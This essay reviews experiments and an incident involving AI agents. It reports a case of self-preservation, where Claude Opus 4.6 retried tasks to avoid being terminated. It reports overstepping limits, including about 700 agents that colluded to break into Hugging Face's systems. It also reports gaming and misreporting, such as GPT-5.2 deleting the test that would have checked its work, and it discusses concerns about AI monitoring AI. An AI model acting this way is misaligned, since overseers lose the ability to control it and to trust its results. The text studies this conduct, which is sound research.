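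An AI judge flagged 51 of these tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimate that the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They think hallucination accounts for some of the Gemini cases. The model could see the names of later tasks in its queue, and it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions.

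In two of the conditions, the experimenters warned agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when this threat was the only change, compared with 14 of 700 without it. These counts are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but there is no sign that it increased it.

Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate fell below 70 per cent, it often retried repair tasks it had failed and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation. If so, it is a mild form, because the agent tries to avoid shutdown by doing its job better.

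An agent can also have a low rate of overstepping because it gives up early. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate, but it tended to give up after four or five turns and completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks. Across all the models, the judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and only 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. A more persistent successor might reach the point where other agents start to overstep, so a low rate may not last.

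### Whether higher costs deter

There is much less evidence about how the downsides of misconduct affect agents' behavior. Monitoring should increase those downsides by making misconduct easier to catch, but it didn't reduce shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. However, there were only four shortcuts to begin with, so the number couldn't have fallen much.

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had far more data. They varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one scenario, an AI assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. Misconduct was considerably more common when the experimenters gave the AI a goal or made its values conflict with people's. When either change had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92 per cent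 of the time.

Two other features had only small effects: whether people would review what the AI did, and whether the misconduct would achieve its purpose. An agent that weighed its options by the threshold formula should care about both, since they affect its chance of success. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect of likely success as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive this misconduct. However, they often described a conflict over several paragraphs and mentioned the act's likely success more subtly, so models may have missed it.

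This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where agents almost never took the shortcut when it was useless. But those agents were using tools on a concrete task and could see what would help them finish it. In the other experiment, models had to infer from a written scene whether hiding a message would change a decision. Models may be better at noticing that a tool doesn't help than at judging whether a scheme will work.

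Järviniemi and colleagues also compared weaker and stronger models, and found no trend towards strategic features, such as goals, threats and oversight, affecting the behaviour of stronger models more. They found some evidence that stronger models respond more to goal conflicts, but the cause may be harmless. In one scenario, recent Claude models responded to a conflict by asking for clarification instead of sending an email.

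### What models say and what agents do

Thorstad instead asked GPT-4o what it would do. The model refused to give people tumours for the sake of cancer research. It also answered that it would not hoard keys in a game that rewards opening chests, because keys score nothing by themselves. Thorstad infers that language models understand what people want well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

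Such answers are weak evidence of conduct because GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing. It had no task to finish and no opportunity to induce tumours, and a model trained on human writing can produce an answer that sounds decent. An agent stuck on a real task has something to lose by acting on the same judgement.

Agents in 2026 often failed to act on such judgements. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 shortcuts and found that 83 were task-directed. In 69 of those, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that marked the boundary, before crossing it. In Azarm and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to configure a server and then deleted the test that would have checked its work. It seems very unlikely that the model would have recommended deleting the test if someone had asked.

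In fairness to Thorstad, neither experiment involved anything close to disempowering humanity, and most runs contained no misconduct. The agents were also different models from GPT-4o. But the experiments show that a model can understand an instruction and still exploit a gap between the instruction and the test.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

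Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they wanted a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The newsletter Platformer had misunderstood the motive and corrected its account after the investigation, which shows how hard it is to infer what an agent wants from a break-in.

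On this reading, the agents sought access for a narrow purpose. Their activity at Hugging Face dropped sharply when the break-in produced nothing useful about the scorer, although many of their runs also ended around then. Self-preservation doesn't explain their conduct well either, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during this period soon joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They thought it would help the shared project, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

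That makes the incident the strongest evidence so far that a reason to acquire resources can outweigh objections the agent itself recognises. But the agents couldn't succeed honestly, as in the last row of the table, and other agents were urging them on. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have joined if their tasks had been solvable or if they had been working alone.

The judgement about motive is also uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one.

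### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation of this conduct is that agents reason from ends to means. Chin (2026) takes this view in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, arguing that systems with tools and an awareness of their situation resist shutdown because they are pursuing goals, not because they have a survival instinct. This explanation fits the finding that agents mostly took shortcuts that helped with the task. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent tried the official route first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in its own words. The Hugging Face agents also planned around their beliefs, including the false belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

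Habits from training could produce much of the same behaviour. If training rewards a model for passing tests, the model might learn to try something else whenever it gets stuck. It would then take more shortcuts when the official route was blocked, and very few when shortcuts were useless, without weighing its options. Training might have instilled the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

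*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different points in its training. It used 76 written tasks from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025), on subjects such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. An AI judge found the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts in 25 per cent of the earliest version's answers. The figure rose to 46.1 per cent early in the stage of training that rewards the model for answers a program can check, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final version.

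More training of this kind did not steadily increase the tendency, and versions of the same model responded very differently to the same tasks. This shows that training matters, but it doesn't show whether training changes a model's ends or its habits. The test also measures what a model writes, not what it does. The peak is the least certain figure, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers there, compared with 88 per cent at the end.

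Ambiguous instructions explain some cases well, though not those in which agents read a clear rule and then broke it. Shortcuts were more than three times as common under a vague rule as under a clear one. In earlier experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a later analysis found that unclear instructions could explain much of the sabotage. Similarly, Azarm and colleagues sent agents a security alert telling them to abandon their work, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Its stated reason was that the alert came as a user message, not a system message, so an impostor must have sent it. That may have been reasonable caution, since the experimenters had no way to send it a system message partway through.

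Some models may instead be imitating human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for survival. A model in a dramatic scene might continue the story. This would explain why, in Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, conflict affected misconduct more than the chance of success did. It explains the results of *Instrumental Choices* poorly, because raising the stakes and adding existential language made no difference there, but blocking the official route made a large difference.

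These explanations can be true of different cases. Imitation is most plausible for models in written dramas, and some form of goal pursuit or trained persistence is most plausible for agents stuck on a practical task. To distinguish goal pursuit from trained persistence, experimenters could make available a method unlike anything in the agents' training, then let the agents discover partway through that it won't work. An agent that reasons from its goals should find the method and later abandon it, while an agent acting from habit is less likely to use it at all.

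### Ends that outlast the task

In most of these experiments, the agent's goal came from an instruction and no longer mattered to it once the task was over. Even Azarm and colleagues' agents, which worked through ten tasks in one long session, had at most 25 turns for each. Such agents have little reason to accumulate resources for later. Bostrom's argument, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, concerns agents with lasting goals of their own, which could use what they acquire for years. Low rates of acquisition in short tasks are weak evidence against that argument, and a break-in to learn about a scorer is weak evidence for it.

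The experiments also mostly do not test convergence. Testing it would require offering the same resource to agents with many different ends, but each task in *Instrumental Choices* has its own shortcut. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise say their results give no direct evidence on such questions, because they have no explicit model of what the AI believes or is trying to achieve.

These experiments also did not gradually increase what an agent had to give up to acquire more. An experimenter could let an agent keep what it acquires from one task to the next, and make it give up more of its assigned work for each additional unit. The point at which the agent stopped acquiring would show how much weight it gives to having more.
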